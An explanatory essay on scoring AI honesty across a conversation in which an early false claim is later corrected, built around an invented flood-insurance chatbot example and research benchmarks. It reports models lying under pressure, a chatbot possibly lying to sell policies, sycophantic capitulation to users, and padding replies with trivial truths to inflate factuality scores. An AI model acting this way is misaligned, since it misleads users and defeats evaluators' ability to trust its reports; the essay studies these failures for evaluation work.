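# Scoring AI honesty over a whole conversation when an early false claim is later corrected

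## One conversation, three scores

AI chatbots sometimes tell users something false and correct it a few replies later. There are at least three ways to score the honesty of such a conversation. Per-turn scoring judges each of the system's replies, or turns, separately and combines the marks. Final-answer scoring judges only the answer the system stands by at the end. Impression scoring judges how close the reader's beliefs have come to the truth, where the reader is anyone who forms beliefs from the conversation, whether by taking part in it or by reading it. The choice of method usually matters little when the system makes no mistakes. When the system makes an early mistake and later corrects it, the same transcript can earn a perfect mark under final-answer scoring, a middling one under per-turn scoring, and one under impression scoring that could be argued to be either positive or negative.

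### The flood-insurance conversation

A homeowner asks a chatbot whether her insurance policy covers flood damage. The policy does not cover it. The chatbot gives five replies, and her estimate of the chance that she is covered changes over the conversation.

| Reply | What the chatbot tells her | True? | Her probability afterwards that the policy covers floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first reply) | | | 0.5 |
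| 1 | The policy covers flood damage | No | 0.9 |
| 2 | She must pay the deductible before the insurer pays anything | Yes | 0.9 |
| 3 | As mentioned, the policy covers flood damage | No | 0.95 |
| 4 | It had no basis for telling her so, and takes it back | Yes | (no figure) |
| 5 | The policy does not cover flood damage | Yes | 0.3 |

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A second homeowner also starts at 0.5, but she hears only the truth and ends at 0.1. She does not end at zero because few people trust a chatbot completely.

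The situation is ordinary. Most homeowners insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, according to *Most Homeowners Insurance Does Not Cover Flood Damage* (2025), a postcard from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Trusted Choice, a group representing independent insurance agents, surveyed 400 consumers and found that 56% did not know about the exclusion, according to Insurance Journal's *Survey* (2024). That figure is a share of a population, not one person's probability, but it makes it believable that a reader would start at 0.5. Homeowners also now talk to chatbots about such policies. Simpson (2026), in *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes*, reported that one insurer's customers can get a quote through a conversation with ChatGPT.

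### Error, lie, retraction

Replies 1 and 3 fail on truthfulness, which concerns whether a statement is true, whatever the speaker believes. Honesty concerns whether a speaker says what it believes and avoids creating beliefs it takes to be false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction but defines honesty a little more narrowly, as stating only what the system believes. It treats misleading someone with true statements as a matter of "broad truthfulness" instead.

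The transcript alone can't show whether the homeowner's chatbot was dishonest. It may have repeated a common misconception in good faith, or its instructions may have rewarded it for selling policies, so it gave the answer that would sell one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy, which is holding a false belief, from lying, which is making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The benchmark uses one prompt that pressures a model to say something false and several neutral prompts that ask about the same fact. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the pressured answer contradicts them, it counts as a lie. In the flood case, the test would be to ask the same model, outside any sales conversation, whether a policy of this kind covers floods. If it consistently said no, that would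 suggest reply 1 was a lie.

This procedure must assume that a model's consistent answers under neutral questioning are its beliefs, which is contestable. Evans and colleagues avoid the assumption with a third category, the negligent falsehood, which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Unless the policy is unusual, Reply 1 probably qualifies, because a government postcard contradicts it. Negligence does not depend on why the system made the statement, so the category includes both innocent mistakes and false claims made to sell something.

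The five replies read the same whether the system was confused or lying, so a score computed from the transcript alone is the same in both cases. Readers have the same difficulty telling the two apart, and may assume the mistake was honest. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a friendly chatbot named Drew made a false health claim and, for one group of participants, corrected it afterwards. Some people in that group took the original claim for a good-faith mistake, although the experimenters had chosen the false statement in advance.

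Reply 4 is a retraction, a statement that withdraws an earlier claim, with or without replacing it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use the word in nearly this sense, for a model's acknowledgment that its answer was wrong, whether or not it then gives the right one. They study only immediate, unprompted retractions, whereas the homeowner's chatbot retracted its claim only after repeating it. A correction is a retraction that also supplies the true answer, so replies 4 and 5 together make one. The difference matters even for a yes-or-no question, where it is easy to overlook, because withdrawing a "yes" does not establish that the answer is "no". After reply 4, the homeowner knows only that the chatbot had no grounds for its claim, and the policy might still cover floods.

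A system capitulates when it withdraws a true claim because the user objected, without any new evidence. This looks similar to correcting a false claim but deserves the opposite mark. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told the homeowner that her policy does not cover floods, then apologised and agreed with her when she replied that this could not be right. The apology would read much like reply 4. Only the facts about the policy distinguish the two, so a scorer who rewards every admission of error will also reward capitulation. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SYCON-Bench, whose "Turn of Flip" metric records the turn at which a model under pressure abandons its initial stance.

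### Three marks for the same transcript

Scored turn by turn, the chatbot gets 0.6 because three of its five replies are true. Factuality benchmarks tend to use this kind of scoring, often claim by claim. For example, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of unsupported claims in a set of multi-turn conversations by the number of claims its judge could check. The score depends on what is counted. If reply 2 had contained four true claims about deductibles instead of one, two of eight claims would be false and the claim-level score would be 0.75, though the homeowner would be no better informed about floods. Leaving out reply 2 as irrelevant to her question would lower the score to 0.5.

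The final answer scores 1.0 because reply 5 is true and the chatbot stands by it. Scoring the final answer is a natural choice for people who test whether a model can complete a task. For example, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) builds its conversations by taking single-turn benchmark problems, such as school mathematics questions, and revealing them to the model piece by piece.

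For the impression score, the homeowner ends at 0.3, while the truth is 0. Consumer regulators and some researchers who study deception by AI systems also look at the overall impression. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately" when judging an advertisement, and it was still considering an advertisement's "net impression" in 2016 (FTC, 2016).

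Subtracting the homeowner's belief of 0.3 from 1 would give a score of 0.7, but whether that is good depends on what the homeowner would have believed otherwise.

### Two baselines for the impression

"Otherwise" could refer to what she believed at the start. She went from 0.5 to 0.3, so by this measure the chatbot helped, moving her 0.2 closer to the truth.

The other candidate is a reader who never saw the false claim, and whose belief in it ends at 0.1. The homeowner's belief ends 0.2 higher, so by this measure the chatbot did harm. This difference is her residual belief, which is how much more a corrected reader believes a false claim than a reader who never saw it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for the underlying effect, in which a claim still shapes someone's reasoning after it has been corrected.

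That both figures come to 0.2 is an accident of the invented numbers. What is no accident is their sum:

(0.5 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The total is the improvement that a conversation free of falsehoods would have produced, and the homeowner received half of it. For one reader and one question, any increase in the improvement reduces the residual belief by the same amount, so the two baselines always rank a set of conversations in the same order. But they have different zero points, so the same conversation can count as good under one and harmful under the other.

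The scores can also disagree when a scorer compares different readers. A homeowner who starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.3 shows an improvement of 0.6, while one who starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.3 shows a loss of 0.1, even if the chatbot used identical words with both. Scoring against the starting belief therefore favors a system that talks to badly misinformed people, since it can mislead them for several replies and still show a net improvement. Comparing with a never-misled reader removes much of this advantage, but the same person can't be both misled and never misled, so the comparison requires a second group of people or a good estimate of what the misled readers would otherwise have believed.

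*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the listener's starting beliefs as the baseline. Its "belief misalignment" measure takes the distance between the listener's final beliefs and the truth, subtracts the starting distance, and divides by the number of replies. A language model stands in for the listener and reports the beliefs. The flood conversation scores (0.3 − 0.5) / 5 = −0.04, which is negative because the listener ended slightly closer to the truth. The paper also computes a per-turn score, the "falsehood count", which is the share of replies containing false information. Despite the listener's improvement, that score would be 2 out of 5, or 0.4.

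Real data can show the same split. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then talked to a chatbot that argued for the theory, others to one that argued against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points in the group that heard the case for the theory. The experimenters then told this group that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started, and Costello and colleagues reasonably conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. But belief fell by 12.1 points among participants who heard only the case against the theory. By that comparison,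 the misled group's belief was still about 6 points too high after the correction. In the second study, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, the corresponding falls were 3.2 and 12.9 points, a gap of nearly 10.

These gaps are at best a rough estimate of residual belief. The correction dealt with specific false claims, while the other group had a whole conversation about why the theory was wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from what people heard, not from a lingering effect of the falsehoods. The chatbot arguing against the theory also made some false claims. A better test would give both groups the same true material.

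Some experiments allow neither comparison. Sen and Lee asked participants to rate their belief after Drew's false claim and again after the correction, but they took no rating beforehand, and every participant heard the false claim. In the flood example, this design would record a drop of 0.65, from 0.95 to 0.3. The drop is a fair measure of how much the correction achieved, but it cannot show whether the conversation as a whole was better than silence, or how much of the error remained.

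### The reader who leaves after reply 3

Suppose instead that the homeowner leaves after reply 3, satisfied. Only one of the three replies is true, so the conversation scores 0.33 per turn and 0 on its final answer. She leaves at 0.95, further from the truth than when she arrived. The same chatbot would have corrected itself had she stayed, but a scorer who collects only full five-reply conversations will leave this one out.

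If a fraction q of readers leave after reply 3 and the rest stay, average belief in the false claim at the end is 0.3 + 0.65q. When q is above about 0.31, this exceeds the starting value of 0.5, so readers end up worse informed on average than when they started, even though everyone who stays gets the right answer.

A harder case is one where the homeowner cancels a separate flood policy after reply 3, believing she is paying twice, and then returns to read replies 4 and 5. The transcript is unchanged, and all three methods give the same marks as before. Impression scoring also misses the cancellation if the scorer measures her beliefs only at the end, because her belief was at 0.95 when she cancelled and had fallen to 0.3 by then.

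A similar case reached a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer named Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled, and he relied on that answer. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not grant the fares retroactively, but Moffatt did not read it, according to the law firm Lerners. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. According to Business Law Today's summary, the tribunal reasoned that having the correct information elsewhere did not matter, because a consumer cannot be expected to check one part of a website against another. The case only loosely matches the homeowner's, because the true statement was behind a link in the same reply rather than two replies later.

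## The case for scoring every turn

The best reason to score every reply is that people act on statements when they hear them, so a statement should be fit to act on when the speaker makes it. The homeowner who cancels her flood policy after reply 3 doesn't know there will be a reply 4, so she can't delay her decision to see whether it retracts the claim.

Evans and colleagues defend a standard of this kind. Their rule against negligent falsehoods applies to each statement, no matter how a particular listener reacted. They rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods because an evaluator would have to trace each statement's consequences to show the damage, and would miss people who never noticed the deception. Under their standard, an evaluator in the flood case needs only the policy, the text of reply 1 and some idea of what other AI systems would have got right, regardless of what the homeowner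 believed or did next.

Marking each reply also shows where a conversation went wrong. Fan and colleagues marked replies at each of three turns and found that error rates rose in later turns on tasks where models had to cite sources, but fell in coding. Part of the rise came from repeated mistakes, since between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first replies turned up again later. Reply 3 in the flood conversation, with its "as mentioned", also repeats an earlier mistake. Marking each reply can reveal drift in accuracy too. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told the now-old Gemini 1.5 Flash to "think again" about mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at the lowest point.

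Another argument for scoring every turn is that it discourages a system from making a false claim and correcting it later. If only the end of a conversation counts, a system that sells insurance can say whatever closes the sale and put the truth in a later reply, which some customers will never read. If every reply is scored separately, nothing in reply 5 can change the score for reply 1. Later replies do change the average score, though, so the argument is weaker when the scores are averaged.

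### Testing statements against beliefs

A scorer can also assess honesty statement by statement. MASK, from Ren and colleagues, does this by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its neutral answers, across 1,500 examples. A language model extracts the position taken in each answer and a program compares the positions, so the scoring doesn't involve a reader. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automated result matched the human one 86.4% of the time.

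Ren and colleagues reported lie rates from 26.6% to 63% for ten leading models of early 2025. Those rates are now out of date, but their finding about training compute is more durable. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A scorer who recorded only whether statements were true would have seen steady improvement.

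MASK tests single responses, so applying it to a whole conversation would require separate neutral questions for each factual reply. It also counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a model can dodge the question or leave out something important without being marked as lying. Evans and colleagues concede a similar gap in their own standard, which a system that never says anything would meet perfectly. A per-turn score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much the system tells people. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) includes one, and 12 of the 13 models it tested recalled fewer of the relevant facts in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones.

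### From replies to a score

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) scores replies claim by claim. It uses a language model to list every claim in a reply, including claims that are assumed rather than stated. The model checks each claim against a reference document and against claims that passed in earlier replies. It sorts the claims that fail into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, matters of opinion, and admissions of not knowing. Verified claims and opinions go into a running store, which the model consults when it checks the next reply.

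The score depends heavily on whether the scorer grades individual claims or whole replies. Human annotators working with Lewis and colleagues found an average of 3.9 claims per reply. If each claim in a four-claim reply has an independent 90% chance of being true, a claim-level scorer will report 90%, while one who fails the whole reply for a single false claim will report 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Lewis and colleagues apply the stricter rule when they compare their method with older benchmarks.

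How finely a text is split into claims also changes its score, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out, and the splitter can add claims the speaker never made. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. A published score should therefore come with a description of its splitting method.

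Scorers must also choose how to combine scores from different conversations. The flood conversation has two false replies out of five. If a second conversation has twenty replies, all true, pooling the replies gives an error rate of 2 in 25, or 8%, while averaging the two conversations' rates (40% and 0%) gives 20%. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support chatbots, averages by conversation so that long ones don't dominate.

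Claims also differ in importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that standard factuality scores are poor at detecting errors in key information. It proposes weighting claims, but notes that it is unclear where the weights should come from. One possible source is *Beyond Precision* (2026), in which a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for centrality to the topic. The paper uses the ratings to decide which facts an answer should include, but they can also weight the flood replies. Rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1 and averaging the two gives a reply's weight. If replies 1, 3, 4 and 5 get top ratings, each has a weight of 1. If reply 2, about the deductible, gets a 2 for relevance and a 3 for centrality, its weight is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. The chatbot's score then falls from 0.6 to 2.375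 / 4.375, or about 0.54.

Severity is separate from importance. Evans and colleagues worry that under a plain average many half-truths could outweigh one clear lie. They suggest giving each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and counting its falsity as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. With *a* = 1, four half-truths of accuracy 0.5 have a total falsity of 2, twice that of one clear lie with accuracy 0. With *a* = 3, their total is 0.5, half that of the lie.

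### What an average over turns hides

The value of keeping a separate mark for each turn is clearest in a benchmark on a slightly different problem, in which the user makes the false claim. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed 20 vision-language models 1,080 images and asked ten questions about each. The first three questions described the object correctly, and the other seven all contained the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus. Two language models judged whether each reply corrected the mistake. They agreed with each other on 97% of the replies to false premises, and agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 360.

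Models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what an object was, 41% of mistakes about its properties and 15% of mistakes about its location. The low figure for location held up fairly well when Ma and colleagues changed the wording, but the gap between the other two did not. On the three accurate questions, about 1% of replies made a needless correction. That average includes models that hardly correct anything, such as GPT-5, which never made a needless correction but corrected only about 8% of the false premises. Qwen-VL-Max is better evidence that a model can correct false premises without disputing true ones, since it corrected 69% of the false premises and under 2% of the true ones.

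Ma and colleagues' main measure is a cumulative rate, the share of all false-premise replies up to a given turn that contained a correction. They also report the rate at each turn, and the two can be quite different.

| Turn | GPT-5.4, this turn | GPT-5.4, cumulative | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this turn | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.345 | 0.179 | 0.239 |
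| 6 | 0.288 | 0.326 | 0.149 | 0.210 |
| 7 | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.294 | 0.140 | 0.169 |

By turn 7 the smaller Qwen model was correcting less than half as often as at turn 4, and its rate then levelled off. The cumulative figure was still falling at turn 10 because it still included the good first turn. Ten of the 20 models lost more than five percentage points between turns 4 and 10, and this Qwen model lost the most, about 16.

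Ma and colleagues don't treat a missing correction as a mistake, since a model may reasonably answer the question and let a harmless slip pass, so these figures are not error rates. When asked which way a "sedan" was facing, GPT-5.4 answered that it faced left. The picture showed a pickup truck, which did face left. A scorer who counts what a reply takes for granted, as Lewis and colleagues do, might mark that answer false.

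The same arithmetic gives the flood conversation, whose marks are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, an average of 0.6. A chatbot that told the truth three times and then ended on two falsehoods would also average 0.6. Anyone who scores by turn should publish the marks in order, because the average doesn't show whether the chatbot recovered or deteriorated.

### True statements that mislead together

Suppose the chatbot never mentions floods. It tells the homeowner that her policy covers water damage from burst pipes, that many of the insurer's customers live beside the river, and that the insurer pays most claims within a week. If all of this is true, every reply gets full marks, but she may well leave believing that she is covered for floods.

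*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. The test set in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) contains deliberately constructed examples called "montage-style lies", which leave every core event of a story intact but change its meaning. Checking the events one at a time is poorly suited to detecting these lies. *SoK* treats the problem as a real limit of formal fact-checking.

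Evans and colleagues answer that the listener can ask questions. If the homeowner asks whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading, or whether a day of her own research would change her mind, the chatbot must either say something checkable or refuse, and a refusal ought to make her suspicious. An answer turns the misleading impression into a claim that a per-turn scorer can mark. But this protects only people who already suspect something, and the homeowner has no reason to. In practice, then, a clean per-turn record rules out false statements but not misleading ones.

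The scorer also can't ignore readers completely. When a statement is ambiguous, Evans and colleagues would weight each interpretation by how likely a reader is to adopt it. The scorer has to estimate how readers would interpret the statement, but that requires much less than measuring what this reader ended up believing.

### How a retraction is marked

Reply 4 is true, so a simple per-turn scorer gives it full marks, as it does the remark about the deductible. Some scorers would give it less, because the policy document can't confirm that the chatbot "had no basis" for its claim. A checker like the one in *VISTA* would probably classify that statement as lacking evidence or not knowing. Under the strict rule that one unverified claim fails a reply, only replies 2 and 5 would pass, for a score of 0.4. If the chatbot had skipped the admission and gone straight to the right answer, it would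 have scored 2 out of 4, or 0.5, so under this rule the admission lowers its score.

Scorers can fix this fault in the rule. Lewis and colleagues themselves argue that admitting uncertainty is part of truthful conversation, and their categories let a scorer leave such admissions out of the error count.

A correction can also look like a contradiction. In the standard version of *VISTA* this shouldn't happen in the flood case, because the policy refutes reply 1 and the false claim never enters the store. But if the checker wrongly passed reply 1, the true statement in reply 5 could count as contradicting an established fact. Scorers designed to detect inconsistency are more likely to make this mistake. Lewis and colleagues tested theirs on 500 dialogues, in half of which a speaker contradicted an earlier turn. When GPT-5 did the checking, giving it the full conversation raised its F1 score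 (a measure out of 100 that reflects both missed contradictions and false alarms) from 24.9 to 86.1. A detector that accurate will presumably flag honest reversals too. The scorer should check reply 5 against the policy and record the reversal separately.

Besides measuring average performance, Evans and colleagues propose a worst-case test that gives retractions special attention. An evaluator finds inputs that produce falsehoods, then asks follow-up questions. The system passes if it doesn't lie to defend its mistake and changes its answer when the evidence goes against it. It is harder to decide whether to reward such admissions in training, since a model might learn to make mistakes in order to retract them.

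### Padding

The most damaging objection is that a chatbot can raise its average by adding trivial true replies. Suppose it adds five to the flood conversation, such as that insurance policies are contracts or that floods involve water. Eight of its ten replies are now true, and its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, though the homeowner has learned nothing more about her policy. With *n* such replies the score is (3 + *n*) / (5 + *n*), so 35 of them would raise it to 0.95 even though reply 1 is still marked zero.

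Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that padding raises scores on real factuality metrics. Models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements easily scored above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. In their example, a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human gets a perfect score. Fan and colleagues limit the effect of long replies by sampling five claims from each, but a random sample from a padded reply is still mostly padding. Sampling within replies also doesn't limit the effect of adding more replies.

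Evans and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested combining several measures. One candidate is the number of falsehoods per question the user asks. The homeowner asked one question and was told two falsehoods, and padding the answer doesn't change that ratio. Weighting replies by importance also limits the effect of padding. If the five trivial replies get the lowest ratings, their weight is zero and the score stays at 0.54.

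Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a filter that keeps only informative claims and drops any claim that another one already implies. If applied unchanged to a whole conversation, the filter would count the false claim in reply 1 and its repetition in reply 3 as one claim, leaving three true claims out of four. The score would rise to 0.75, even though the repetition raised the homeowner's belief from 0.9 to 0.95. A scorer of conversations should therefore remove duplicates only among the true claims and count every false one.

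Someone still has to decide which true claims are too obvious to count. Jiang and colleagues measure how surprising a claim is, given a list of things that are nearly always true of the topic. But the remark about the deductible, though obvious to an insurance agent, may be new to a first-time home buyer.

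## The case for scoring the final answer

A speaker who retracts a claim no longer stands behind it, so a fair judge should hold the speaker only to what it still asserts. On this view, the flood chatbot should get full marks because it openly retracted its false claim. Per-turn scoring still penalizes it for that claim.

Final-answer scoring also protects inquiry, because people often reach a right answer by saying a wrong one aloud and seeing why it is wrong. A doctor may name a likely diagnosis before the test results arrive, then drop it if the results contradict it. If every abandoned guess counted against her, she would have a reason to stay silent until she was certain, and her patients would learn less in the meantime.

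### What a retraction cancels

The first argument rests on a common view in the philosophy of language that asserting something commits the speaker to it. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* defends a version in which the speaker is committed to the claim's truth. *Actually Scratch That* treats assertions, orders and promises as acts that change what people owe each other. If a speaker breaks a promise, for example, the hearer has grounds for complaint.

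Caponetto (2018), in *Undoing things with words*, describes retraction as a second-order speech act, one that cancels the obligations and entitlements an earlier speech act created. Amendment only adjusts the earlier act's strength. Reply 4 retracts the chatbot's claim in reply 1. If the chatbot had instead followed reply 1 with "it probably covers floods", it would have amended the claim.

On this account, the final answer includes every statement the chatbot has not withdrawn. If the chatbot had skipped reply 4, reply 5 would contradict replies 1 and 3 without withdrawing them. Strictly, the chatbot would still be standing by all three, though many readers would assume that the newer statement replaced the older ones. A final-answer scorer should therefore check what the chatbot has withdrawn as well as whether its last statement is true.

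Hedged claims give final-answer scoring a small advantage. Suppose the chatbot had said that the policy *might* cover floods, then read the exclusion. The philosopher John MacFarlane holds that speakers must retract such a claim if it is false in light of what they know now. On a more traditional view, the claim was true given what the chatbot knew then, and some critics deny that the way people retract claims favors MacFarlane's theory. Retraction has been a key test in this debate since MacFarlane's 2014 work, according to Bordonaba-Plou and Villanueva (2023). A per-turn scorer has to take a side before marking the "might". A final-answer scorer can avoid this by waiting for the settled answer.

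The theory also limits the argument because, as Caponetto points out, a retraction doesn't undo the effects the earlier act has already had. Reply 4 releases the chatbot from its claim, but it doesn't restore the flood policy the homeowner already cancelled.

### How a final-answer benchmark works

Most evidence about final answers comes from tests of competence, which measure whether a model gets a task right. The best known is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one of its problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to have 60. The researchers split the problem into five pieces. The first piece is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and a later one adds that the snowballs melt. A language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. Whenever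 the model under test offers a full answer, a program extracts and checks it.

The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. A model that answers before it hears about the melting will probably say 3 hours. This mistake doesn't directly lower its score, because each conversation is scored by the model's best attempt. *MAIGO* (2026), which reuses the set-up, describes this as scoring the final answer. For right-or-wrong questions, the best attempt and the final answer get the same score, because the conversation stops at the first correct attempt. But stopping there means the test never shows whether the model would have kept to that answer. It also requires a judge who already knows the answer, and the homeowner has no such judge to end her conversation when the chatbot is right.

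Even with this generous rule, the 15 models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole question at once. The rewording explains little of the loss, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message. Across ten runs of each question, the models' good runs (90th percentile) scored only 16% lower, but the gap between these and their bad runs (10th percentile) more than doubled, so the models could still solve most of the problems but much less reliably.

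Early wrong assumptions seem to be part of the reason. The 2025 version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that, on coding and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison is only suggestive, since models may answer early on different kinds of problems. However, even correct programs were 27% longer when the task was split across several messages than when it was given in one, which the researchers attribute to assumptions left over from earlier attempts.

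A model takes its own earlier replies as input whenever it writes a new one, and it appears to rely on them too much. Guessing aloud may therefore harm its reasoning more than a doctor's, which would weaken the argument from inquiry. Final-answer scoring penalizes an early guess only if it makes the final answer worse.

### Current models

The loss has shrunk only slightly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the same research team retested newer models and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

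*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 414 tasks and scored only the final response. Splitting a task across turns lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%, but results varied widely by task. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% on code whether or not the task was split, while on database queries five quite different models all scored between 42% and 43% in split conversations. Scores that close are more likely to reflect a limit in the test itself than a weakness the models share.

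Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it. In one example, a customer buying four bags for $300 suggests buying two, then decides against it. The right answer is still $300, yet such proposals lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 points. Many of the new errors contained the rejected content. The models were treating a withdrawn statement as if it still applied. A retraction is meant to prevent this, although here the user, not the model, withdrew the statement.

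Training can recover much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching the small model to wait for the details before answering.

### Final answers to factual questions

Two other benchmarks come closer to measuring honesty because their questions are about facts. *KnowMT-Bench* has 801 questions in medicine, finance and law, each preceded by one to four lead-in questions. The model writes its own replies to the lead-ins, but the benchmark scores only its last reply. One language model splits that reply into statements, and another compares them with a reference answer. The losses can be modest, as with Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage fell from 19.9 to 17.7 out of 100.

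The researchers then took 100 finance questions and replaced this model's earlier replies with answers that people had checked. Its final answers were better than when it was asked the question with no prior conversation. When the researchers instead inserted errors into GPT-4o's previous reply, errors related to the final question harmed the final answer most. A final-answer score therefore reflects some early mistakes. But in ordinary conversations, the correlation between the accuracy of the earlier replies and that of the final one was only 0.36, so one accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. A good final answer is therefore weak evidence that the earlier replies were true.

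Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, either immediately or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural chat, related topics, vague talk about invented things, or attempts to steer the model toward the wrong answer. The study scored only the final turn, where the models could also answer "I don't know". Length alone did not reliably worsen the results. Phi-4-mini's ratio of right to wrong answers improved in longer conversations with every kind of lead-in. Qwen2.5-7B did worse as misleading conversations grew longer, and it also said "I don't know" less often.

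If the reason for scoring final answers is that speakers should be held responsible for what they assert, a scorer should report false answers separately from "I don't know" responses. Without any lead-in, DeepSeek-7B was right 14% of the time, wrong 44%, and said it didn't know 42%. Phi-4-mini was right 61% of the time and wrong 38%. The two models differ by 47 points on correct answers but only 6 points on false ones.

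### Where a draft ends and an assertion begins

Scoring the final answer requires a rule for what counts as a draft. The chatbot might decide in its private reasoning that the policy covers floods, then correct itself before replying. It might also make the claim in a reply and take it back either within that reply or several replies later, as in the flood conversation. All three conversations score 1.0 because the correction comes before the end. In the first case the homeowner never sees the false claim, and in the second she probably reads the correction moments later. The third is the only case in which she has a complete answer she could act on before the chatbot corrects it.

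The speech-act account suggests that the chatbot makes an assertion when it gives the homeowner a reply that it presents as something to rely on. Its private reasoning isn't addressed to her, so it contains no assertion to retract. A claim corrected within the same reply is a borderline case, since she may read the text as it appears and stop before the correction. The chatbot can also commit itself to less by marking a claim as provisional, for example by calling it a first guess that it hasn't checked against the policy. This works only if it doesn't attach the same warning to everything.

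This line weakens the case for final-answer scoring. If each finished reply is an assertion, then scoring the final position in each reply is the same as per-turn scoring, and the flood conversation scores 0.6 again. The argument from inquiry gives a good reason to ignore mistakes that the reader never received, but a much weaker reason to ignore reply 1, which the chatbot presented as settled.

Software can also count an answer as final at a different point than a reader would. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, requires a model to call a "finish" function when it completes a request. In 56.1% of the dialogues, the model GPT-OSS wrote its answer as ordinary text instead, so the benchmark treated the request as still open. A reader would probably have taken that text as the answer.

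### Objections and replies

Some users leave before the correction. A defender of scoring the final answer can reply that the last answer each user saw counts as final. This is sensible, but it can change the result drastically. *KnowMT-Bench* reports that about 77% of the multi-turn, knowledge-heavy conversations in a public chatbot collection ended after two or three turns, 14% after four, and 9% later. If homeowners left at those rates, 77% would leave with the false answer, 14% with a retraction but no replacement, and only 9% with the truth. Real homeowners might stay longer, particularly if an answer puzzled them, and Neergaard and colleagues cite an average of 16 turns from another study. Either way, the scorer needs data on when people leave.

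*LLMs Get Lost* tested adding a closing turn that restated the whole question, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. The paper calls this unrealistic because nobody, including the chatbot, knows in advance which turn of a real conversation will be the last.

Many conversations have no single final answer. The homeowner might ask about floods, then deductibles, then how to file a claim. The scorer can score the system's last position on each question, though someone must decide which statements answer which question. This works less well for open-ended discussion, where there may be no settled position.

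A chatbot may also reach the right final answer by yielding to the user. If the homeowner had objected that her policy surely excludes floods, the chatbot might have agreed just to please her and still earned full marks. A scorer can test for this by running the conversation twice, with the user pushing once toward the truth and once away from it, and giving credit only if both versions end correctly. Neergaard and colleagues' misleading lead-ins cover only the second version.

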